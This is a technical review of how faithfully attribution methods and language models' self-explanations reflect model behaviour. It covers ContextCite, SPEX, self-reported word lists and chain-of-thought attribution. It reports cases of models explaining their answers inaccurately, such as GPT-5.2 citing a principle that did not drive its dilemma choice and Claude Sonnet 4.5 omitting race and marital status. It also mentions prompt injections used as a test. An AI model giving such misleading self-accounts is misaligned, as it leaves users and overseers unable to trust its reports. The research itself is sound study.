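An average over targets from 5% to 95% gives little information about short highlights. Huang and Chan found that real attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the words, which is longer than what people would normally call a highlight. In their example curves, for Llama on single film-review sentences, most methods have an advantage on sufficiency between 50% and 65%, and some have one on comprehensiveness from about 60%.

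Huang and Chan suggest two explanations. The model may need more context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the wrong words highest. A third possibility is that a text with most of its vectors blanked is too unfamiliar to the model for any choice of words to matter. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their masked inputs may still differ from natural text.

They also argue that the corrected scores don't simply reward dense attributions, because random attributions are the most evenly spread of all and do poorly. This is convincing for sufficiency but weaker for comprehensiveness, where random attributions did not always do poorly.

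Tests based on how words rank in importance can reverse the original bias. Huang and Chan also removed or restored words in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the predicted label changed. On IMDb with the smaller Llama, value zeroing, which gives sparse attributions, did best in both directions, although it had come last on the original soft sufficiency. It has some advantage here because it also works by blanking words. Grad-ELLM did worse than most methods at restoring words. Huang and Chan attribute this to its density, because when many words have similar scores, a little noise can change their order.

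A random baseline is useful only if it is the same length as the explanation. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random attribution, so values above 1 are better than random. For ordinary erasure at 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, the random highlight is as long as the real one, so the ratio is fair. For soft erasure, the random attribution may keep eighty words while the real one keeps eighteen, in which case a ratio below 1 is not evidence against the real attribution. A soft-erasure score can be interpreted only alongside the number of words kept and the result for a random selection of the same size.

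## Sparse explanations that predict how the model responds to deletions

A more demanding test than keeping or removing the highlighted words is to delete random parts of the text and check whether the explanation predicts the model's output after each deletion. Some sparse explanations do well on this test, which is the best evidence that an explanation can be both sparse and faithful.

### Fitting a simple model to the responses

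The procedure starts with many copies of one text, each with different parts deleted, and records the language model's output for each copy. It then fits a surrogate, a much simpler model that predicts the output from which parts are present. A linear surrogate has the form

g(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weights w₁ to wₙ serve as attribution scores, and the explanation is sparse if most of them are zero. LIME works this way, but gives more weight to copies with few deletions.

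The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(v) − g(v))² / Σ(f(v) − f̄)²,

where f(v) is the model's actual output, f̄ is its average, and the sums run over a set of test deletions. A perfect surrogate scores 1. One that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A weight of zero means the explanation predicts that deleting that part of the input won't change the model's response, whatever else is missing. Random deletions test this prediction directly. If the deletions are also new, the explanation can't have been tuned to the test, unlike a highlight selected by a search because it passed a sufficiency test.

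### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to documents in a model's prompt to find the sentences that led the model to make a statement. These sentences may not support the statement; for example, the model may have misread them.

ContextCite deletes each sentence with a probability of one half and records the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. It converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which suit a linear surrogate better because they have no upper or lower limit. It then fits the weights with LASSO regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The penalty sets small weights to exactly zero.

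In one example, Llama 3 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite found with only 32 random deletions that two sentences had most of the influence. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate described the model well.

The penalty imposes part of this sparsity. Ordinary regression with 98 weights and 32 observations has infinitely many perfect fits, and the penalty selects a sparse one. But a sparse fit would predict the effects of new deletions badly if the statement depended a little on every sentence. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only logarithmically with the length of the text. Good predictions from 32 deletions are therefore evidence that few sentences mattered.

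Cohen-Wang and colleagues also looked for sparsity without the penalty. They deleted each sentence on its own and counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the statement's probability. In news summaries and answers based on Wikipedia articles, the count was often small even for long texts. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for tabular data. Reversing a prediction required changing only a few features to typical values for most common types of model.

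Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the predictions with the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions, so a surrogate only has to rank the deletions correctly. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close to ContextCite with Llama 3 but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

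Their strongest evidence comes from prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document, because the researchers knew what caused the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3. On two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% and 85% of the time. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That ranking may have been right, because the model refused even without the planted text.

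These results are for whole sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words instead on a reading task, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but it predicted random deletions less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words depend on one another more than sentences do. The case for sparse explanations is therefore weaker for words, and most highlights are made of words.

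### How repeated evidence disappears

Suppose a statement's log-odds are 4 higher if at least one of two identical sentences is present. Deleting one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. Random deletions do better, giving each a weight of 2, because removing one copy lowers the log-odds only if the other is already missing, which happens half the time.

With ten copies, however, removing one matters only if the other nine are already missing, which happens in one of 512 cases. Each copy's weight is then about 0.008, and the penalty can easily set all ten weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest checking the surrogate on a few extra deletions. That check would rarely catch this case, because a random deletion removes all ten copies only once in 1,024 times.

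One of their examples may show this effect. Asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, Llama 3 correctly named the Liberal Party. The largest weight was 0.039, compared with 34.3 for a sentence that one news summary drew on. Such low weights could mean that the model knew the answer from its training, or that the article names the party so often that deleting half the sentences never removes it.

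ContextCite can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first, so ContextCite may not credit the document's sentence about his birth year for the age.

### Combinations such as "not good"

An invented example shows a different weakness of single-word weights. The second column below gives a sentiment model's scores, where positive numbers mean a positive review. The third column gives the best predictions a linear surrogate can make.

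| Words present | Model's score | Single-word surrogate | Surrogate with a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "not" | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| "not", "good" | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The linear surrogate has an R² of 0.69 and gives "not" a weight of −3 and "good" a weight of 0. Adding "good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 2 when "not" is present, so its average effect is zero. A highlight based on these weights would contain only "not", even though deleting "good" always changes the score by 2.

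Adding a term for the two words together fixes this. With weights of 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −4 for the pair, the surrogate reproduces all four scores, so R² is 1. The explanation is still sparse, but it includes a weight for a combination of words, which a list of single-word scores cannot express.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches long texts for combinations of words that jointly affect a model's output. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment and miss the double negative. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible combinations, too many to try in a long text, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter and that each involves few words. It chooses which words to delete using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering messages from noisy signals, then decodes the changes in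 the model's output to identify the important combinations.

Kang and colleagues tested each surrogate on 10,000 random deletions per text. The table shows average R² on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. SHAP is a standard way to approximate Shapley values. The terms in the second column can be single words or combinations of words.

| Words in review | Terms SPEX used | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
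|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 369.9 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 208.7 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 149.7 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 113.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 512–1,013 | 86.1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 81.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The perfect score in the first row is the least impressive. SPEX collects at least 16,128 outputs for a short review. For reviews of up to 14 words, this is more than the number of possible deletions, so the test deletions were hardly new. The surrogate also wasn't sparse, since it used an average of 37% of all possible combinations.

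The last row is much better evidence. SPEX could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible deletions for reviews of more than a thousand words, but about 82 terms still accounted for 71% of the variation in the model's output.

On longer texts, the fit fell along with the number of terms, while the number of outputs collected rose only to about 43,000. SPEX may therefore have missed combinations, so the drop in terms doesn't show that the model uses fewer of them. The unexplained 29% could consist of many weak effects, as in a review with forty mildly positive remarks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the underlying structure isn't sparse.

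SHAP's negative scores also need careful interpretation, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the model's output on the full text, not to predict the effect of random deletions. LIME is a fairer comparison. Pairs alone captured most of the benefit where Kang and colleagues could test them. On reviews of 32–63 words, a method limited to single words and pairs scored 0.90, against 0.93 for SPEX.

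The fit was lower for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote answers to questions about Wikipedia articles of 64–127 sentences. With sentences as the units, SPEX scored 0.63 and LIME 0.53.

Kang and colleagues also gave this model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The correct answer is not to pull the lever, but the model chose it only 11.8% of the time. In SPEX's explanation, many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching counted against the correct answer. As the explanation suggests, deleting that sentence raised accuracy, in this case to 20.8%. This is only one example, but anyone with access to the model can repeat the check.

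### What "sufficient" means

Instead of fitting a surrogate afterwards, *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains the model to select sufficient words itself. The method, sufficient subset training, gives each token a number between 0 and 1 and selects those at 0.5 or above. The same network then reads the text again with the other tokens replaced. The training loss is

prediction error + λ × (error in reproducing its own answer from the subset) + ξ × (sum of the tokens' numbers).

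The second term rewards a subset for preserving the model's answer when everything else is replaced, and the paper distinguishes three versions of this requirement. In the first, a fixed value, such as BERT's mask token, replaces everything else. In the second, random words replace it, and the subset must preserve the answer with high probability. The third and strictest version, which the paper tests only on images, requires the subset to preserve the answer for every possible replacement within some range.

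The next table shows how much text each method kept and how often the predicted label stayed the same. Anchors, an existing method, looks for a few words that usually preserve the label when other words vary. "Sufficient input subsets" is Carter and colleagues' method.

| Method | IMDb: text kept | IMDb: mask token | IMDb: random words | SNLI: text kept | SNLI: mask token | SNLI: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
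| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.60% | 89.10% | 10.00% | 40.24% | 35.24% |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% |
| Trained with mask tokens | 28.96% | 98.05% | – | 39.00% | 95.88% | – |
| Trained with random words | 49.70% | – | 95.67% | 53.69% | – | 95.35% |

The Anchors results on IMDb depend heavily on what replaces the deleted words. The same highlights, for the same model, preserved the label 89% of the time with random words around them and 40% with mask tokens. Neither figure is the correct one unless the explanation specifies the replacement.

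The trained subsets were highly sufficient but not short, containing about half the text when random words replaced the rest. On IMDb with mask tokens, Carter and colleagues' method did almost as well with less text and no special training. The gap on SNLI was much larger, but it may not come from better highlights. The two existing methods explained ordinary models, while the new models had been trained on texts full of replacements. This training lowered accuracy on normal texts by less than one percentage point.

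Label encoding may also be a problem, because the network has read the whole text when it selects the words. Random replacement words should make a code harder to use, because the network can't easily distinguish them from the original words. This may partly explain why the subsets grew, although the paper attributes the growth to random words sometimes pushing the prediction the other way.

On images of handwritten digits, the order was reversed. The method kept 23.69% of the pixels when the rest were replaced with black, but only 0.65%, about five pixels, when they were replaced with random values. Those five pixels preserved the model's answer 99% of the time. They seem to me more like a code for the answer than a reason for it, since a purely black or white pixel may stand out among random greys, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

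### Accurate on average, wrong on matching inputs

Suppose a surrogate has non-zero weights for five words. If each word has a 50% chance of deletion, all five survive in only 1 of 32 copies. The surrogate could be wrong about all of those copies and still be right about 97% of copies overall. Yet a reader of the highlight probably wants to know about the copies that contain all the highlighted words.

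Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) separate these two kinds of accuracy. Fidelity error is the surrogate's average squared error over random variations of the input. Relevance error measures how far the model's output differs from its original output on only those variations that share the features named in the explanation. For example, suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income of at least $65,000 and low debt. If the model refuses 2% of applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

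In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently did worse on relevance. They attribute the lower error to the fact that LIME's surrogate need not reproduce the model's output on the original input, while their explanations must match it exactly with at most k non-zero weights.

For explanations that meet both conditions, they prove that

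relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where σ sets how close the variations stay to the original. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). With five features and σ = 0, this probability is one half and the multiplier is 32, for the same reason that all five words survive in 1 of 32 copies. With σ = 2, features keep their values 88% of the time and the multiplier is only about 1.9. A good average fit is therefore a much stronger guarantee when the variations are close to the original. A smaller k also tightens the bound, so sparsity helps here. The bound works in one direction only, because an explanation can be right about matching inputs and still predict the others badly.

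ContextCite's deletions and SPEX's test deletions correspond to σ = 0. Each test deletion on a thousand-word review removes about 500 words, so an R² of 0.71 is little evidence of how well an explanation predicts the effect of deleting three words from the full review. Kang and colleagues tested small deletions separately by removing the few most influential words or sentences. On texts too long for other methods that search for combinations, removing SPEX's choices changed the output more than removing those of single-word methods.

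Texts with half their words missing are also out of distribution for most models, and a deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John, so the second sentence's weight reflects both the loss of its information and the change in the third sentence's meaning. ContextCite removes text, while SPEX replaces it with an unknown-word marker. A surrogate fitted to one kind of deletion has not been tested on the other, and the Anchors results on IMDb differed by about 50 percentage points between two kinds of replacement.

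## Language models asked which words mattered

SPEX needs thousands of outputs to explain one answer, but a chatbot's user can just ask the model which words mattered. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative and then names "hate" as the most important word. This explanation is sensible, but the model writes it as it writes any other text, and nothing forces it to match the computation behind the classification.

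How many words a model names depends largely on the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify film-review sentences and then name about a fifth of the words as the most significant. For a sentence about a film that "takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", it named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". When asked in a different prompt to score every word and punctuation mark, ChatGPT scored 18 of the 19, leaving out only the last "you". Each score was at least 0.1, and "watch" ranked below "inside", "film" and "subject". ChatGPT gave the same classification both times, though its first explanation covered only 16% of the tokens.

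The scores also depend on whether ChatGPT writes them before or after classifying the sentence. For another sentence, it gave 11 of 18 tokens a score of exactly zero when it wrote the scores first, and none when it classified first. The score for "conflicted" changed from −0.5 to 0.8. The sparsity of such an explanation therefore doesn't show how many words the model used.

### Early tests

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word lists with LIME highlights of the same length on 100 sentences. When ChatGPT classified first, its lists were about as sufficient as LIME's (0.25 against 0.26, lower is better) but less comprehensive (0.11 against 0.18, higher is better). Removing either kind of highlight changed the classification 31% of the time. The comparison had no random baseline. The confidence figures were round numbers that ChatGPT wrote itself, because its actual probabilities were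 not available.

The round numbers also created sparsity. When the prompt asked for scores first, deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. A method that scores words by deleting them one at a time would give these words zero, even if some had a small influence that rounding hid. Asking for an explanation also changed the classifier, lowering its accuracy from 92% to between 80% and 88%.

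Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, made a stricter request. They asked a model to identify the words it could not do the task without. They then replaced those words with a redaction marker and gave the redacted text to the same model in a new conversation, so that the earlier request could not influence the second answer. This time, the model could also answer "unknown".

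Faithfulness depended on the model and the task. Lists from the largest Llama 2 model were faithful on simple reading questions and on judging whether one text follows from another, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did far better than the others on film reviews. The reading questions depend on only two words, a person and a place, so a very short list can be complete, but a long review may repeat its verdict many times.

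This check doesn't penalize long lists, so a model could pass by listing every word. Madsen and colleagues also excluded the texts that the models misclassified, which could be a large share of a dataset.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) studied three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The words the models selected agreed well with human judgement but did not necessarily explain the models' decisions fully and accurately.

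### Equal numbers of words from three sources

A fairer test compares three equally sized sets of words, one listed by the model, one selected by an attribution method and one chosen at random. The tester masks each set separately in the original text and records how often the model's answer changes. The random set provides a baseline for the disruption caused by masking that many words.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, ran this test on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 300 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 300 claims from FEVER and about 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In each text, they masked as many words as people had highlighted.

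In one e-SNLI pair that illustrates what the test can detect, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second describes ten children playing. People highlighted "five" and "ten", while Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing". Masking the numbers removes the contradiction, but a model could still detect it if Llama 3's words were masked, because both numbers would remain.

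The untuned models were too weak for a useful test on two of the datasets. On e-SNLI, which has three possible answers, their accuracy was between 31% and 38%. Masking the entire text never changed the answers of Mistral or Llama 2, so no highlight could have done well. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained each model further on the classification tasks. The table shows how often masking changed the answer after this training. "Gradients × input" multiplies each word's gradient by the word's numerical representation.

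| Model and dataset | Model's list | Gradients × input | Random words | Human highlight | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, e-SNLI | 16.3% | 41.3% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68.7% |
| Mistral, FEVER | 7.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
| Mistral, biographies | 8.8% | 16.8% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2, e-SNLI | 33.0% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 57.3% |
| Llama 2, FEVER | 8.3% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
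| Llama 2, biographies | 14.2% | 16.8% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3, e-SNLI | 22.3% | 46.0% | 28.3% | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3, FEVER | 11.3% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3, biographies | 16.1% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 22.3% | 73.2% |

Gradients × input beat the model's own list in all nine comparisons, though some gaps are small. For Llama 3 on the biographies, the gap is about three texts. On e-SNLI, the lists from Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words. Attention weights and plain gradients did worse than the model's list in three of their combined 18 comparisons.

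The e-SNLI prompt supplied the label and asked which words were most relevant to understanding how the two sentences were related, not which words the model had used, so a good answer to the prompt could still fail the test. Models also sometimes listed too few words or words that were not in the text, and the tester then masked fewer words than for the other methods.

The further training may also have hurt the lists, because it taught the models to classify, not to explain. The F1 score for overlap between Llama 3's lists and the human highlights on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0 out of 100. On the biographies, where the untuned models were already 83% to 90% accurate, masking the words that untuned Llama 3 listed changed 36.9% of its answers. Masking the words picked by the best attribution method changed 28.8%, and masking random words changed 4.5%. This result is an exception to the general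 pattern, and attribution did better for the other two untuned models.

In the same study, a few high values dominated Llama 2's gradients × input attribution scores before the further training, with an average skewness of 3.37. After the training, the average was 1.42. The model with the more concentrated scores was also the one whose answers on e-SNLI and FEVER did not change even when the whole text was masked.

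### When the answer stays the same

A list of words can be faithful even if deleting them leaves the model's answer unchanged. A listed word may be redundant, like "great" in a review that also contains "superb". But deleting an irrelevant word, such as "film", would also leave the answer unchanged. Deleting the listed words in combination with others can distinguish the two cases, because once "superb" is gone, deleting "great" changes the answer and deleting "film" does not.

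The biographies show how much redundancy matters. Masking the same human highlights changed 44.0% of Mistral's answers before the further training and 14.2% afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more clues in the remaining text.

A model can also fill in missing words. ChatGPT gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a positivity score of 0.9. Cutting this to "One of the, movies" lowered the score only to 0.8, and removing "One" as well lowered it to 0.5. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses the missing words or treats the gaps as typing errors, much as a person would.

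Doi and colleagues masked each word of a tweet in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, masking that word changed the answer for only 34.2% of tweets. With two possible labels, masking this word will change the answer if masking any single word can, so no one-word list could have passed for about two-thirds of the tweets. Masking the word the model named changed the answer for 12.4% of tweets, about a third of the maximum possible.

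They then trained the model to name the words found by masking. The table shows how often masking the named word changed the answer on new texts.

| Model | Tweets: before | Tweets: after | SNLI: before | SNLI: after | News topics: before | News topics: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | 12.0% | 30.0% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 24.8% | 19.9% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 14.0% | 25.5% | 17.7% | 29.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

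Every list had exactly one word before and after training, so sparsity can't explain the improvement. Training on the correct labels alone raised the figures by at most 0.6 percentage points and often lowered them. The lists probably improved because the models learned something about the effects of masking, but the training examples and the test used the same kind of masking. The results therefore show that models can learn to pass this test, but they are weaker evidence that models can report their reasoning in general.

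### Predicting answers to altered questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies a different test to 18 models available in January 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. A model first answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer an altered question. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

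For six of the seven datasets, the altered question describes another real record that differs in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol. This avoids the strange inputs that come from deleting words. The seventh dataset consists of generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The datasets contain 7,000 pairs of questions in total, and the results are averages over five predictors.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

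(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the score is about 35%. The last column below shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible improvement | All predictors wrong |
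|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
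| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

For all 18 models, explanations improved predictions on average. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. On the self-driving dilemmas, however, explanations from the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made predictions worse.

A perfect score was not always possible, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, but the explanations still scored well below that.

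Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes in the answer. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect, so Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Across the five families, the score was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations.

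This small but consistent advantage is the best evidence here that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider can't infer from the answer. Another model could also provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The shared part could still be faithful, since two models may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

These results do not contradict those of Fayyaz and colleagues. A model might correctly explain that an employee is likely to leave because of a short time in the job, which helps readers predict its answer about a longer-serving employee. It might still be bad at picking the two words whose masking would change its answer. The baselines also differ. Fayyaz and colleagues compare a model's word list with attribution scores, while the newer study compares an explanation with no explanation. The newer study also used stronger models and much longer explanations,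 so its better results can't be credited to either change alone, and they don't show that a three-word list would be faithful.

### Naming too much and leaving things out

Mayne and colleagues distinguish two ways an explanation can fail. It may name a feature that had no influence, or omit one that did.

Their example of the first error is a dilemma in which a self-driving car can continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which means the principle had not determined its choice. The explanation also left out gender, the only thing that changed, so this case arguably contains both errors.

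In the paper's example of the second error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year. Its long explanation gave most weight to her occupation and did not mention her race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, the prediction changed to no. At least one of the two omitted features probably mattered, but the example can't show which, because both changed at once. Across the income questions, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not, so the example doesn't show a general tendency to hide the influence of race.

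A shorter list can leave out more irrelevant words, but it is also more likely to omit words that mattered. Suppose a model uses five words of a 20-word review. If the prompt asks for ten words, the list can include all five but must also include at least five that had no effect. If the prompt asks for two, the list can avoid irrelevant words but must omit at least three that mattered, even if the model can identify all five. Llama 3's one-word highlights similarly left out the phrase that decided which adjective applied.

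A list of words can also omit how the words work together. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that needs to match the name "Rodney" in a claim with the same name in the evidence. Listing "Rodney" does not show that the match mattered. In the soccer example, "five" and "ten" are important only because they differ.

The harm from an omission depends on what the reader was told. The claim "the most important word was 'hate'" allows for other influences, but "these are all the words that mattered" rules them out. Testing the first claim requires comparing "hate" with the other words, and testing the second requires checking that changing the unlisted words does not change the answer.

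A longer explanation can include more of the relevant features, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's omission shows that the model may still leave some out. For the Qwen 3 models, predictors did better with the explanations written for the user, which averaged 135 words, than with the models' written reasoning, which averaged 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt asked for the important features in the explanation but not in the reasoning, and predictors may have struggled to find them in the longer text.

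## Token attributions over a chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before a language model's answer and can affect it, because the model computes each new token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. An attribution method can therefore score tokens in the reasoning as well as in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 7 apples and buys 5 more. How many does she have?" and the model writes "7 + 5 = 12" before answering "12". A reader of a heatmap may want to know which prompt words led to "7 + 5 = 12", which parts of the reasoning led to the answer, or whether the model added 7 and 5. Attribution scores can help answer the first two questions, but they provide little evidence about the third, since a model could reproduce the whole line from its training and then copy the 12.

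Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either that the text of a chain of thought represents the model's hidden computation or that its written steps contribute to the answer. If a model writes "7 + 5 = 12" from memory, that step would contribute to the answer without representing the hidden computation.

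### When direct scores mislead

Suppose a reasoning step has 0.8 of the influence on an answer, and prompt word A has 0.9 of the influence on that step. Word A also affects the answer directly, by 0.05, while word B affects the answer only directly, by 0.10.

| Prompt words | Direct effect | Effect through the reasoning step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
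| All others | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.13 |

Direct attribution ranks B first, so a one-word highlight would show only B, although A has almost eight times as much total influence. The direct scores are correct, but they leave out 80% of the influence on the answer.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a case in which Qwen 3 8B answered a question that depended on facts in three sentences of the prompt. Direct attribution credited only one of those sentences, which could not have produced the answer by itself. The highlight was sparse, probably because the other facts had reached the answer through the model's own sentences.

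Direct scores may be especially sparse for final answers. Wei and colleagues computed the normalised entropy of the scores at each point in the output, for four models and five datasets. The entropy usually stayed level or rose slowly through the reasoning, then fell sharply at the end. This drop probably occurs because the last lines mostly restate a result from shortly before. A short list of direct influences on those lines can be accurate and still leave out how the model reached the result.

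### Adding up the indirect routes

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method that can score how much each earlier sentence affected each sentence the model wrote. Older approaches keep only the scores of the prompt sentences and add them up. CAGE also keeps the scores of the model's own sentences and builds a graph, with an arrow from each sentence to every later one it influenced. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest so that the scores on the arrows into each sentence the model wrote add up to 1.

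If W is the table of these weights, the total influence is

Y = W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. W contains the direct influence, W² the influence through one intermediate sentence, W³ the influence through two, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can influence only later ones.

We can picture the result as a random walk backwards from the answer. From each written sentence, the walk jumps to an earlier sentence or a piece of the prompt with probability equal to the weight of the arrow between them, and it stops when it reaches the prompt. The credit for a piece of the prompt is the probability that the walk ends there, which is 77% for word A in the example above.

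To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz blanked out prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the model's original output. The faster the probability falls, the better the ranking. They used five underlying attribution methods and two versions of the measure. On two tasks, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE outperformed direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on maths word problems, by 16% on average.

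The 80 comparisons overlap, so they are not independent, and some of the wins are tiny. Qwen's score on a fact-listing task improved only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better) with one underlying method, while its score on multi-step questions improved from 0.307 to 0.233 with another. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with fitted surrogates such as ContextCite.

They also checked whether CAGE finds every sentence that a maths problem requires. They added irrelevant sentences to each problem and counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. With three relevant sentences, each needs between 17% and 50% of the credit. CAGE had better coverage than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It still covered fewer than half of the relevant sentences in 16 of the 20.

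This second test is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it assumes that the model used every sentence a correct solution needs, and used them about equally. If the model relied mostly on one sentence, a faithful attribution would score poorly, so the test favours attributions that spread credit over the relevant sentences.

The scaling step also keeps CAGE from showing when the prompt hardly mattered, because a sentence that the model would have written after almost any prompt still passes all its credit back to the prompt. Replacing negative scores with zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices by arguing that scores can otherwise grow very large or cancel out as they pass through the graph. They report that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse, but in their own figures, removing the scaling slightly improved the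 score for Qwen 3 8B with one underlying method, from 0.351 to 0.346.

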